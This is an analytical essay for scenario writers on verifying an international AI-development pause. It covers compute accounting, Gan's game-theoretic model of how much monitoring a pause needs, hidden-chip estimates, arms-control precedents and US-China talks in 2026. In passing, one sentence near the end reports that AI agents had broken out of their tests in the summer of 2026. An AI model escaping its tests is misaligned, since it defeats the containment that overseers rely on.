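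The location of a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart propose *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors check the register, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A treaty with a lower compute ceiling needs a more complete register and much better inspection. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half capacity perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Under the 10²⁴ ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the owner would have to account for about 99.7% of that work before inspectors could rule out a prohibited run. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶, the share would be about 68%.

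*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network record the data that enters and leaves groups of chips. The operator commits to the records in advance, and inspectors evaluate a random sample on computers with no outside connection. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, however many records there are. If only 0.01% are false, the sample has to be about 30,000. Sampling can expose widespread false records of declared work with few checks, but it gives no information about undeclared chips.

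Another approach is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. Training a large model across many chips requires exchanging far more data than answering customers' questions, so a suitable limit would make training inefficient but still allow the answers. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code. They also describe a secure processor that would sit next to each AI chip and check its computations. One version could take less than two years to design and test, and engineers could then fit it to existing chips.

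| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Satellite images, electricity use, chip makers' sales records | Available now |
| How many chips a declared site holds | Visits, counts and cameras | Available now, if governments grant access |
| Where a chip is, without a visit | The chip reports its location | Needs new chips or an added processor, and better protection against tampering |
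| Whether a site is training a large model | Limits on data flow between chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment; some retrofit work is under way |
| Whether the register of work is accurate | Re-running a random sample | Designs exist, but rivals lack a facility that both trust |
| Whether a model has the properties its owner claims | Joint tests inside protected hardware | Simple versions are close, but they may not withstand a determined state, and the science of testing is young |
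| What researchers are working on | Interviews, whistleblowers, published research | Available now, but depends on people being willing and able to speak |

In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. The work has advanced since then, but Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes parts of the retrofit for existing data centres as in progress. But Friedman reports that the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

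The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends hardware testbeds, a fully verifiable data centre and government research programmes. Engineers also need diplomats to make some choices first. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools and would profit from demand for them, explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some tools can check only one claim each. It wants governments and AI developers to say which claims matter most.

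### What inspectors can hardly observe

A better training algorithm is hard to detect because it is an idea, which uses no electricity until someone runs it and leaves no factory records. Small-scale research on ordinary computers is almost as hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own draft.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that restrictions on giant data centres only buy time, since researchers who can still publish freely will probably find an algorithm that needs little hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gave no source for the figure. If the 90% claim is right, a treaty can rely on chip inspections for longer, but otherwise it also needs restrictions on research, which Scher and colleagues include in their draft.

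Plan A's rule that companies publish their research also helps secret projects, which can read the same papers. This is one reason Plan A favours slowing algorithmic progress and raising capability by adding compute, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses the burden of verifying that something does not exist. An inspector can confirm a declared site by visiting it, but failing to find an undeclared site is only as informative as the search was thorough. A scenario can reasonably say that inspectors are 90% sure no secret project exists, but should be wary of saying that they know.

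The use of finished models is also hard to monitor. The same model, running on the same chips, can answer customers' questions and help to design its successor. To check how people use a model, inspectors have to know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring that site closely. Such monitoring matters most in scenarios where existing AI systems already do much of the research.

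### When inspection exposes a state to attack

Even perfect verification instruments would not guarantee a treaty, because governments have to accept them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) examines this problem. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom do.

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side that a state is complying, but the same information may help that side attack. Suppose a rival needs to see 60% of a weapons programme to be confident that the state is complying, but the state becomes vulnerable if the rival sees more than 40%. No level of inspection meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming even though each would prefer a treaty. If the state could safely reveal 70%, any level between 60% and 70% would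 work.

The evidence for the argument comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, for example, inspectors thorough enough to prove that the government had disarmed would also have learned a great deal about the forces that protected it.

Under an AI treaty, inspectors could learn where data centres are, how the best models are made and what military purposes a government uses them for. Plan A differs from an ordinary arms treaty on location, because revealing where new data centres are is part of its design for mutually assured compute destruction. But that doesn't make it safe to reveal military work, and Friedman notes that each party would still have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

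Vaynman returned to the problem with Tristan Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which asks why states control some technologies and not others when almost all of them have both civilian and military uses. They argue that the answer depends on distinguishability and integration. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation when it is low. *Integration* is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. If a technology is highly integrated, a close inspection exposes many other secrets. Controls are therefore hardest to agree on when a technology is highly integrated and its uses are hard to distinguish. Their comparison of modern weapons technologies strongly supports this.

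Limits on battleships are easy to verify, because a battleship has no civilian use and an inspector can count it without learning much else. AI is close to the opposite extreme. The same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army, and companies, ministries and armed forces may all use the same data centre.

A treaty could make training easier to distinguish from serving customers by confining large-scale training to special sites and equipping the others only to serve customers. Governments can also limit what inspectors see. Kokotajlo, for example, would make companies' research data centres transparent but keep customers' conversations private. Neither measure helps much if a government's most valuable military work takes place at the research sites.

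The available verification methods also depend on the timing of the treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An early treaty would therefore rely on visits, interviews and access to code, the methods that reveal the most. Methods designed to reveal the least, such as cryptographic proofs and computers that both sides trust, are among the least ready. A scenario with a treaty in 2028 has to explain why two rivals would accept such intrusive methods. One with a treaty in 2035 can assume better instruments, but AI systems may be more dangerous by then.

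### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan combines detection, response and the cost of inspection in one model. A leading country and a follower agree to pause AI development, but either may secretly resume. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, a value they split equally if both pause or both race. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

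These assumptions give the following values, in the notation of the compute-cap game:

- Both pause: R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- One cheats and gets no answer: T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1
- One waits while the other advances: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month while a country is cheating, and the victim has a response window of *w* months. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−*mw*). A cheat who escapes detection gets 3.2. If the victim finds out in time, it resumes its own programme, and both countries get the racing payoff of 1. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

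2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*),

which gives *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, which lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A country will sign only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1, the value of racing, so the most monitoring either will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month (an average of one every 18 months). Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

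The follower in his example is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up after the leader stopped. It gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the treaty after monitoring costs |
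|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the treaty is worth, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, the example's 36-month pause would hold until month 31.8, when too little time remains before its scheduled end for a cheat to catch up. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

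A government that responds slowly loses much of this time. If the victim needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date falls to month 10.9. Keeping research teams and chips ready to resume could therefore help a treaty as much as better detection would.

Countries can also make the treaty more valuable. If both agree to do the same safety research during the pause and can verify it, the risk of catastrophe falls. Cheating becomes less tempting, and the countries are willing to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause holds until month 25.5.

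Deterring a cheat is a lower standard than catching one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of escaping detection in time. The risk of being caught deters cheating only because the consequences would be so severe. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheat within 12 months would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A scenario should specify which standard its leaders want, since a president may not accept a treaty that a determined rival would probably break.

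### How far to trust the nineteen months

Gan's values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The result also depends on the victim being willing to respond. At the level of danger in the AI Futures Project's example, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than resume, so its threat to resume is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe can make punishment less credible, even though it also makes cheating less attractive.

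The model's monitoring cost includes only resources, and Gan notes that it leaves out the security cost that Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposure to the other side's inspectors added a security cost of 13.5 per unit of monitoring for each country, half as much again as the resources, the critical window would rise to about 10.3 months and the pause would last less than six months. If the security cost were more than 20 per unit, the treaty could not start.

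Money may be a smaller obstacle to verification than political resistance. In their summary of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the initial hardware for Plan A at less than $10 billion, with monitoring adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments that spend hundreds of billions on AI could afford that, but they might still refuse to let a rival's engineers install the equipment.

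Extending Gan's equations to Plan A's five-year pause gives a limit of about 37 months, even if monitoring costs half of his baseline. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the baseline to cover all five years.

These figures assume that compute doubles every six months, or grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. In Plan A, countries use tradable limits on compute to hold economic growth to one doubling a year, which suggests much slower growth in compute during the pause. In the next table, the first two results are Gan's, and the others apply his method to slower growth.

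| Growth of compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 months | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 0.6 | 18.9 |
| Doubles every year | 0.3 | About 35 |
| Doubles every 3 years | 0.1 | About 99 |

A five-year pause becomes supportable if compute growth slows to roughly 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling about every year and a half. A scenario that includes a long pause should therefore specify how fast compute grows during it. An agreement to slow that growth may help verification more than extra inspectors would.

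Gan's example and Plan A differ in two ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's begins later, when AI matches top human experts and other countries have had years to approach the frontier. Rivals at a similar level have less time to respond. If the two countries were equal and a lead worth 12 months of progress were decisive, Gan's limit would fall to month 12.4. If a six-month lead were enough, the countries would never sign.

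The other difference works in Plan A's favour. In Gan's model, the cheat succeeds when it overtakes the frozen leader, whereas the concern in Plan A is a secret project that reaches superintelligence, which takes much longer. Gan finds that a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the level of top human experts first. Whether the treaty has months or years to catch a cheat depends on what a temporary lead would allow the cheat to do, so a writer should decide that before choosing a response window.

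### Checking Plan A's own estimates

Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Governments would still have to choose to declare them, and someone would have to check the declarations, so this figure doesn't mean that inspectors have verified anything. The same is true of the 98.5% of chips that Alexander expects the two countries to trace.

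The uncounted remainder would still be large. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. One per cent of this is 2 million. The secret Chinese project in the side story has only about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total, so a count accurate to within 1% could miss a project four times as large. The scenario relies on other evidence, such as intelligence and the project's electricity use, to find it.

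They estimate that if the United States carried out its side of the plan competently, a Chinese effort to hold back chips, started a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the side story, but it doesn't account for the chance that someone detects the project later.

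Smuggling estimates provide an independent check on the side story's figure of 500,000. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock at the time. The median already exceeds the story's figure, but it would be only 0.33% of the 2029 stock. If smuggled chips remained 3% of the total, there would be 6 million in 2029, twelve times as many as the story assumes.

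That calculation probably overstates the danger. Smuggled chips are hidden from American export officials, but many may be in commercial data centres that China could declare under a deal. However, manufacturers' records are less useful for tracing chips that have already left legal channels. Plan A's estimates would be more reliable if the two governments accounted for smuggled chips before the pause, perhaps by offering an amnesty to owners who declared them.

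How much a hidden stock matters also depends on the treaty. At half capacity, 500,000 H100s could do a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about half an hour. The same stock is tolerable in Plan A because it is small compared with the compute everyone else uses openly. Plan A's reassuring estimate therefore doesn't carry over to a treaty that stops almost all large-scale training.

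Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is the most sensitive to improvements in algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, 500,000 chips could do after five years what about 120 million could do at the start. At a factor of 1.5 a year, they could do the work of about 3.8 million. Plan A is meant to slow this progress, so the estimate depends on how well its restraints on research work. Alexander himself expects verification to fail once researchers can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university.

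The authors are more confident about 2040 than about the early 2030s, because they expect lie detectors and privacy-preserving audits to have ruled out any secret project by then. Both are on their list of technologies they want accelerated. Friedman's objection about timing is stronger for the beginning of the deal, when the scenario moves from prototypes to almost complete accounting in about three years. Inspectors could count chips on that schedule if both governments cooperated, but it is much less clear that they could also have reliable instruments at every large site.

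### What to ask about verification in a branch

The answers below are invented. Those in the right-hand column may still be wrong, but a reader can check them.

| Question | An answer that stipulates | An answer that argues |
|---|---|---|
| What do the inspectors check? | They check compliance. | They count the chips at declared sites and re-run a sample of the recorded work. |
| How would anyone find an undeclared site? | Satellites spot it. | Analysts compare chip sales with declarations every quarter, then check unexplained electricity use. |
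| Who decides that a finding matters? | The alarm goes off and both presidents respond. | More than 20,000 missing chips counts as serious, and the accused state has 30 days to explain. |
| What does the victim do, and how soon? | It retaliates. | It resumes training at a site that it has kept ready, within six weeks. |
| Why does the inspected state accept the exposure? | Both sides agree to full transparency. | Inspectors see chip counts and samples, and military work stays at separate sites with too few chips to train a frontier model. |
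| Do the tools exist on the date in the story? | New chips enforce the treaty. | Inspectors begin with visits and cameras in 2028 and add monitoring devices after joint tests in 2030. |
| Does the response window shrink while both sides comply? | The treaty holds until 2040. | Compute may double only every two years, and the deadline for detecting a violation gets shorter each year. |

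## Testing the premise that issues can be linked

If a pause in AI development would benefit one country and harm the other, the harmed country needs compensation, however good the inspectors are. Governments rarely pay each other cash for a treaty, so the compensation is usually a concession on another issue.

### The arithmetic of a package

In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explain how linking issues can benefit all sides. At the time, linkage usually meant leverage, as when a strong government threatened trouble on one issue to get its way on another. Some agreements would raise the total benefit but leave one country worse off, and few voters would accept paying a foreign government to make up its loss. Two such agreements with different losers can pass together when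 neither could pass alone.

Suppose country A leads in AI, makes the best chips and is frightened of the technology. Country B is behind and less worried. The figures are each country's gain or loss compared with no deal.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause AI development | +4 | −1 |
| A lets B buy advanced chips | −2 | +3 |
| Both measures together | +2 | +2 |

B would refuse to pause without the chips, and A would refuse to sell the chips without the pause. Both would accept the package, because each gives up something the other values more.

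Even with the package, A and B would still haggle over what share of the chips A gives B. B would gain from any share above a third. At exactly a third, B breaks even and A keeps about 3.3. The two would therefore argue over every share between a third and the whole, and patient governments could do so for a long time.

Linkage also gives each side something to withhold. B has no reason to honour a pause that leaves it 1 a year worse off, but under the package A would stop delivering chips if it caught B cheating. By the same condition as for the compute cap, B complies if its discount factor is at least 0.33, since cheating brings 3 instead of 2 until A notices and 0 afterwards. A, which could benefit from the pause and stop the deliveries, needs at least 0.5. These thresholds are low because B's benefit is assumed to end when deliveries stop, but chips go on working. If B kept half the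 benefit, its threshold would double to 0.67.

### How packages come apart

James Sebenius, who had served in the American delegation to the Law of the Sea talks, treated the agenda as something negotiators choose. In *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) he showed that adding an issue or a party can create or destroy room for agreement. Suppose B also asks A to end arms sales to Taiwan, which is worth 1 to B and costs A 5. The package is now worth −3 to A, so A refuses it, and the two governments lose a deal they both wanted.

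Each issue also brings its own opponents at home. Chip sales alarm defence officials, tariff cuts alarm manufacturers, and inspections alarm the companies that must admit inspectors. If each issue had an 80% chance of getting past its opponents, and the chances were independent, a package of three would have a 51% chance and a package of five 33%. These estimates are too low for some packages, because an issue can bring supporters too. Farmers who expect to sell soya beans to China may lobby for a treaty that they would otherwise ignore.

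After a linked deal is signed, a dispute over one issue can end the agreement on the others. If the pause and the chip sales each had a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious dispute, each would have a 59% chance of lasting five years on its own. If a dispute over either ended both, the chance of both lasting five years would be 35%.

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea combined rules on passage through straits, which the American navy wanted, with a system for mining the deep seabed, which developing countries wanted. States had to accept all of it or none. The Reagan administration refused to sign because it disliked the mining rules, but declared that it would treat the navigation rules as customary law, and so claimed the rights it wanted anyway. A scenario writer who links two issues should check whether either party could likewise take the part it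 wants and reject the rest.

Some goods are also hard to trade whatever the other side offers. Selling advanced chips to its main rival, unlike selling soya beans, might make a country easier to attack, and a government worried about relative gains will count that against the deal. A put its loss from selling chips at 2 on the assumption that B honours the pause. If B breaks out, A will face a rival that trains its models on the chips A supplied, so A should enter a larger number if it doubts that B will comply.

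### The NPT: reactors for restraint

States that renounce nuclear weapons under the NPT get two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but sets no deadline. West Germany and Italy, which had nuclear industries to protect, cared a great deal about the promise on civilian use.

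It is harder to say how much restraint the help produced. Many of the states that signed had no bomb programme to give up, and the strongest candidates for building a bomb often had American protection as another reason to hold back. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the financing of a power reactor and the wider relationship, and South Korea dropped the plan. This was also linkage, but the alliance probably mattered more to South Korea than the reactor did.

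Offering civilian nuclear help in return for restraint also carried the risk that countries would use the help to build weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This doesn't prove that the help caused the programmes, because countries that want a bomb may also seek out such help. But the risk is still a concern for any plan to offer access to AI in return for restraint in AI, because a general-purpose model is harder to separate from its military uses than a power reactor is.

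The NPT is a good precedent for a branch in which the United States and China together offer benefits to countries with no frontier AI of their own. It is much less useful for a bargain between the United States and China, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states in the 1960s and so were on the same side of the deal.

### The Montreal Protocol: a threat and a fund

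The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later restricted other trade with them, so a country that stayed out to profit from CFCs would lose much of its market. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply.

China and India still held out, because they expected hundreds of millions of their citizens to buy refrigerators and didn't want to pay more for them. In London in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for the extra cost of switching. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and allowed up to $80 million more if large countries like these joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state is now a party.

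This is the best of the three precedents for linkage. The trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out, the fund lowered the cost of joining, and the timing of the two accessions fits the explanation. But conditions were unusually favorable. The American government calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did it, and DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the substitutes. The leading country already wanted the treaty, so linkage only had to bring in the others. CFCs also had little military value, and helping China make better refrigerators didn't worry the Pentagon.

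In AI, a rule that only members may buy chips, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, could serve the same purpose as the trade restrictions, and shared profits could serve the same purpose as the fund. Both could bring more countries into a treaty that Washington and Beijing had already signed, but neither would persuade those two governments to sign it.

### The Baruch Plan: who goes first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the American plan for an Atomic Development Authority to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The authority would have the right to inspect anywhere. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of atomic energy.

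Each side therefore had something the other wanted. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union had a closed territory where it could build one in secret. They disagreed largely over the order of disarmament and controls. Under the American plan, controls came first, and the United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls were shown to work. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out controls alongside or afterwards.

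Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would open its industry and stop its own programme while the United States still held the only bombs. Disarming first would require the United States to give up its advantage before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

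The dispute over sequence may not have been the only obstacle. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, his spies had already obtained much of the knowledge on offer, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any version. But that dispute would have been enough to stop even a willing Soviet government.

The same problem arises in AI if Washington offers chips in exchange for inspections. Beijing would want the chips before it opened its data centres, and Washington would want the inspections before it shipped the chips. The usual remedy is to make the exchange in instalments. If A delivered the chips in ten lots, each after a clean inspection, it would risk losing only 0.2 at a time instead of 2. This works for chips, money and tariff cuts, but less well for inspections, because inspectors who have learned where a secret site is can't unlearn it if the next instalment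 doesn't arrive. A branch with a linked bargain should therefore state the order of the exchanges as well as what is exchanged.

### What the two sides could trade

AI branches usually use four kinds of offer. The last row of the table comes from the trade truce between the two countries, not from a scenario.

| Offer | Who would have to concede | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, or looser export controls | The United States, with the allies that make chips and chip-making machines | The chips keep working if the deal fails, and they add to military power |
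| Access to frontier models | The leading companies and their governments | The owner can cut off access overnight, and buyers may copy a model's abilities by training on its answers |
| A share of AI's economic benefits | Whichever country leads when the profits come | The money arrives years after the signature, and a later government may refuse to pay |
| Security assurances | The nuclear powers to smaller states; Washington and Beijing to each other, above all over Taiwan | The promise is hard to test before a crisis |
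| Assured supplies of critical minerals | China | Beijing would give up its strongest means of pressure |

Scenarios tend to miss an advantage that access to models has over chips. If the models stay in the owner's data centres, the owner can switch off access as soon as it finds a violation. But the buyer knows it could lose access this way and will value the offer less. China, which has capable models of its own, may not value it much.

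Neither the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues nor Plan A specifies a payment to the leading country.

### What wins Beijing may lose Washington

Friedman objects that Plan A's terms would win Beijing's support but lose Washington's. The plan's defenders can reply that the lagging party generally has more reason to want a deal. That is probably true of Beijing, but it implies that China should be the one making concessions. In the worked example, the leader wanted the pause and the follower didn't. Suppose instead that the pause is worth −2 to the United States and +4 to China. Adding chip sales at the old values makes the package worth −4 to the United States and +7 to China, which gives Washington even more reason to refuse. A package that could pass would have China offer something instead. If a guaranteed supply of minerals were worth 3 to the United States and −1 to China, the United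 States would gain 1 overall and China would gain 3. A writer who agrees that the laggard is keener should therefore have Beijing make the concessions, and explain why Washington would find them enough.

There may be no lead over China large enough for Washington to agree to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Americans keep finding new reasons to fear that China is catching up, and many of the reasons are weak. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks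 the advanced chips to use that power for computing. Another is that Chinese researchers are leaving, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Qian's argument weakens the case for linkage more than Friedman's does. A trade can compensate the losing side only if its loss has a definite size. If American officials feel threatened whatever the gap, no quantity of minerals or soya beans will compensate them for narrowing it, and they will see every concession from Beijing as proof that holding out works. But a fear based on poor evidence might shrink with better evidence, which an agreement to share information could provide. Qian's observation also comes from conversations with people who favour tighter export controls, and a president can overrule them.

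### The record of 2026

The United States and China were already trading concessions before AI safety entered their talks. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip makers and arms manufacturers use, in response to President Biden's wider controls on chip technology. In 2025 it added controls on rare earths during the fight over President Trump's tariffs. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China suspended the measures for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October. This was a real exchange, but an odd one, because each government was mostly lifting restrictions it had recently imposed.

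According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the presidents agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

#### September: the Washington summit

The AI agreement took shape days before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York, and The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that they discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents. On 24 September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

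The summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American statement beside the Chinese one, which calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

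The same announcement also covered trade. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The Americans got less on rare earths, where Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026) reports only that the two sides were still working on American concerns about shortages.

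Neither side had said what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

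Days before the summit, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union had called for common standards and for the UN to consider a body, modeled on the IAEA, that could verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign.

#### November: chips, then Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects it to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in command. The incident channel would let each side alert the other directly. In the same speech, he mentioned the tariff cuts and China's promised farm purchases as other parts of the relationship, not as things traded for the dialogue. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences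 between the two countries.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The new rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempted companies based in the United States and took effect on the day of the meeting. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip* also cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. He told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

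China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the chip rule broke the two leaders' understandings. But at the 19 November meeting, Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting left out the chip rule, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the scope and workings of the incident mechanism were still unclear. The first official accounts also gave no starting date for the $30 billion of tariff cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

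After the talks, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would stop American companies from building data centres abroad. He added "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

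Four days later China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027, close to the end of the wider trade truce on 10 January. The ban covers gallium, and the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity supply. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. China asked for talks and reserved the right to respond.

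### Traded, or only announced together

In a trade, at least one party accepts something it dislikes because of what it gets elsewhere. The AI items of September and November don't fit that description. A dialogue and a telephone line required little of either government, and both had reasons to want them after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their tests. The tariff cuts were already balanced, at $30 billion each way. No reported term made the AI channel depend on coal, tariffs or rare earths, or made any of those depend on the AI channel. The presidents announced these things together because they were meeting and needed results to show from the summit.

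Two facts suggest that the leaders may have reached a private understanding. Trump apparently held back some chip limits for the sake of the visit, and Beijing objected that the new rule breached what the leaders had agreed. But both facts concern chips and trade. The clearest evidence that AI safety was separate is that Beijing was still asking for cooperation on it three days after Washington tightened the chip controls. If the two issues had been linked, China would have had strong reason to suspend cooperation on AI safety in protest.

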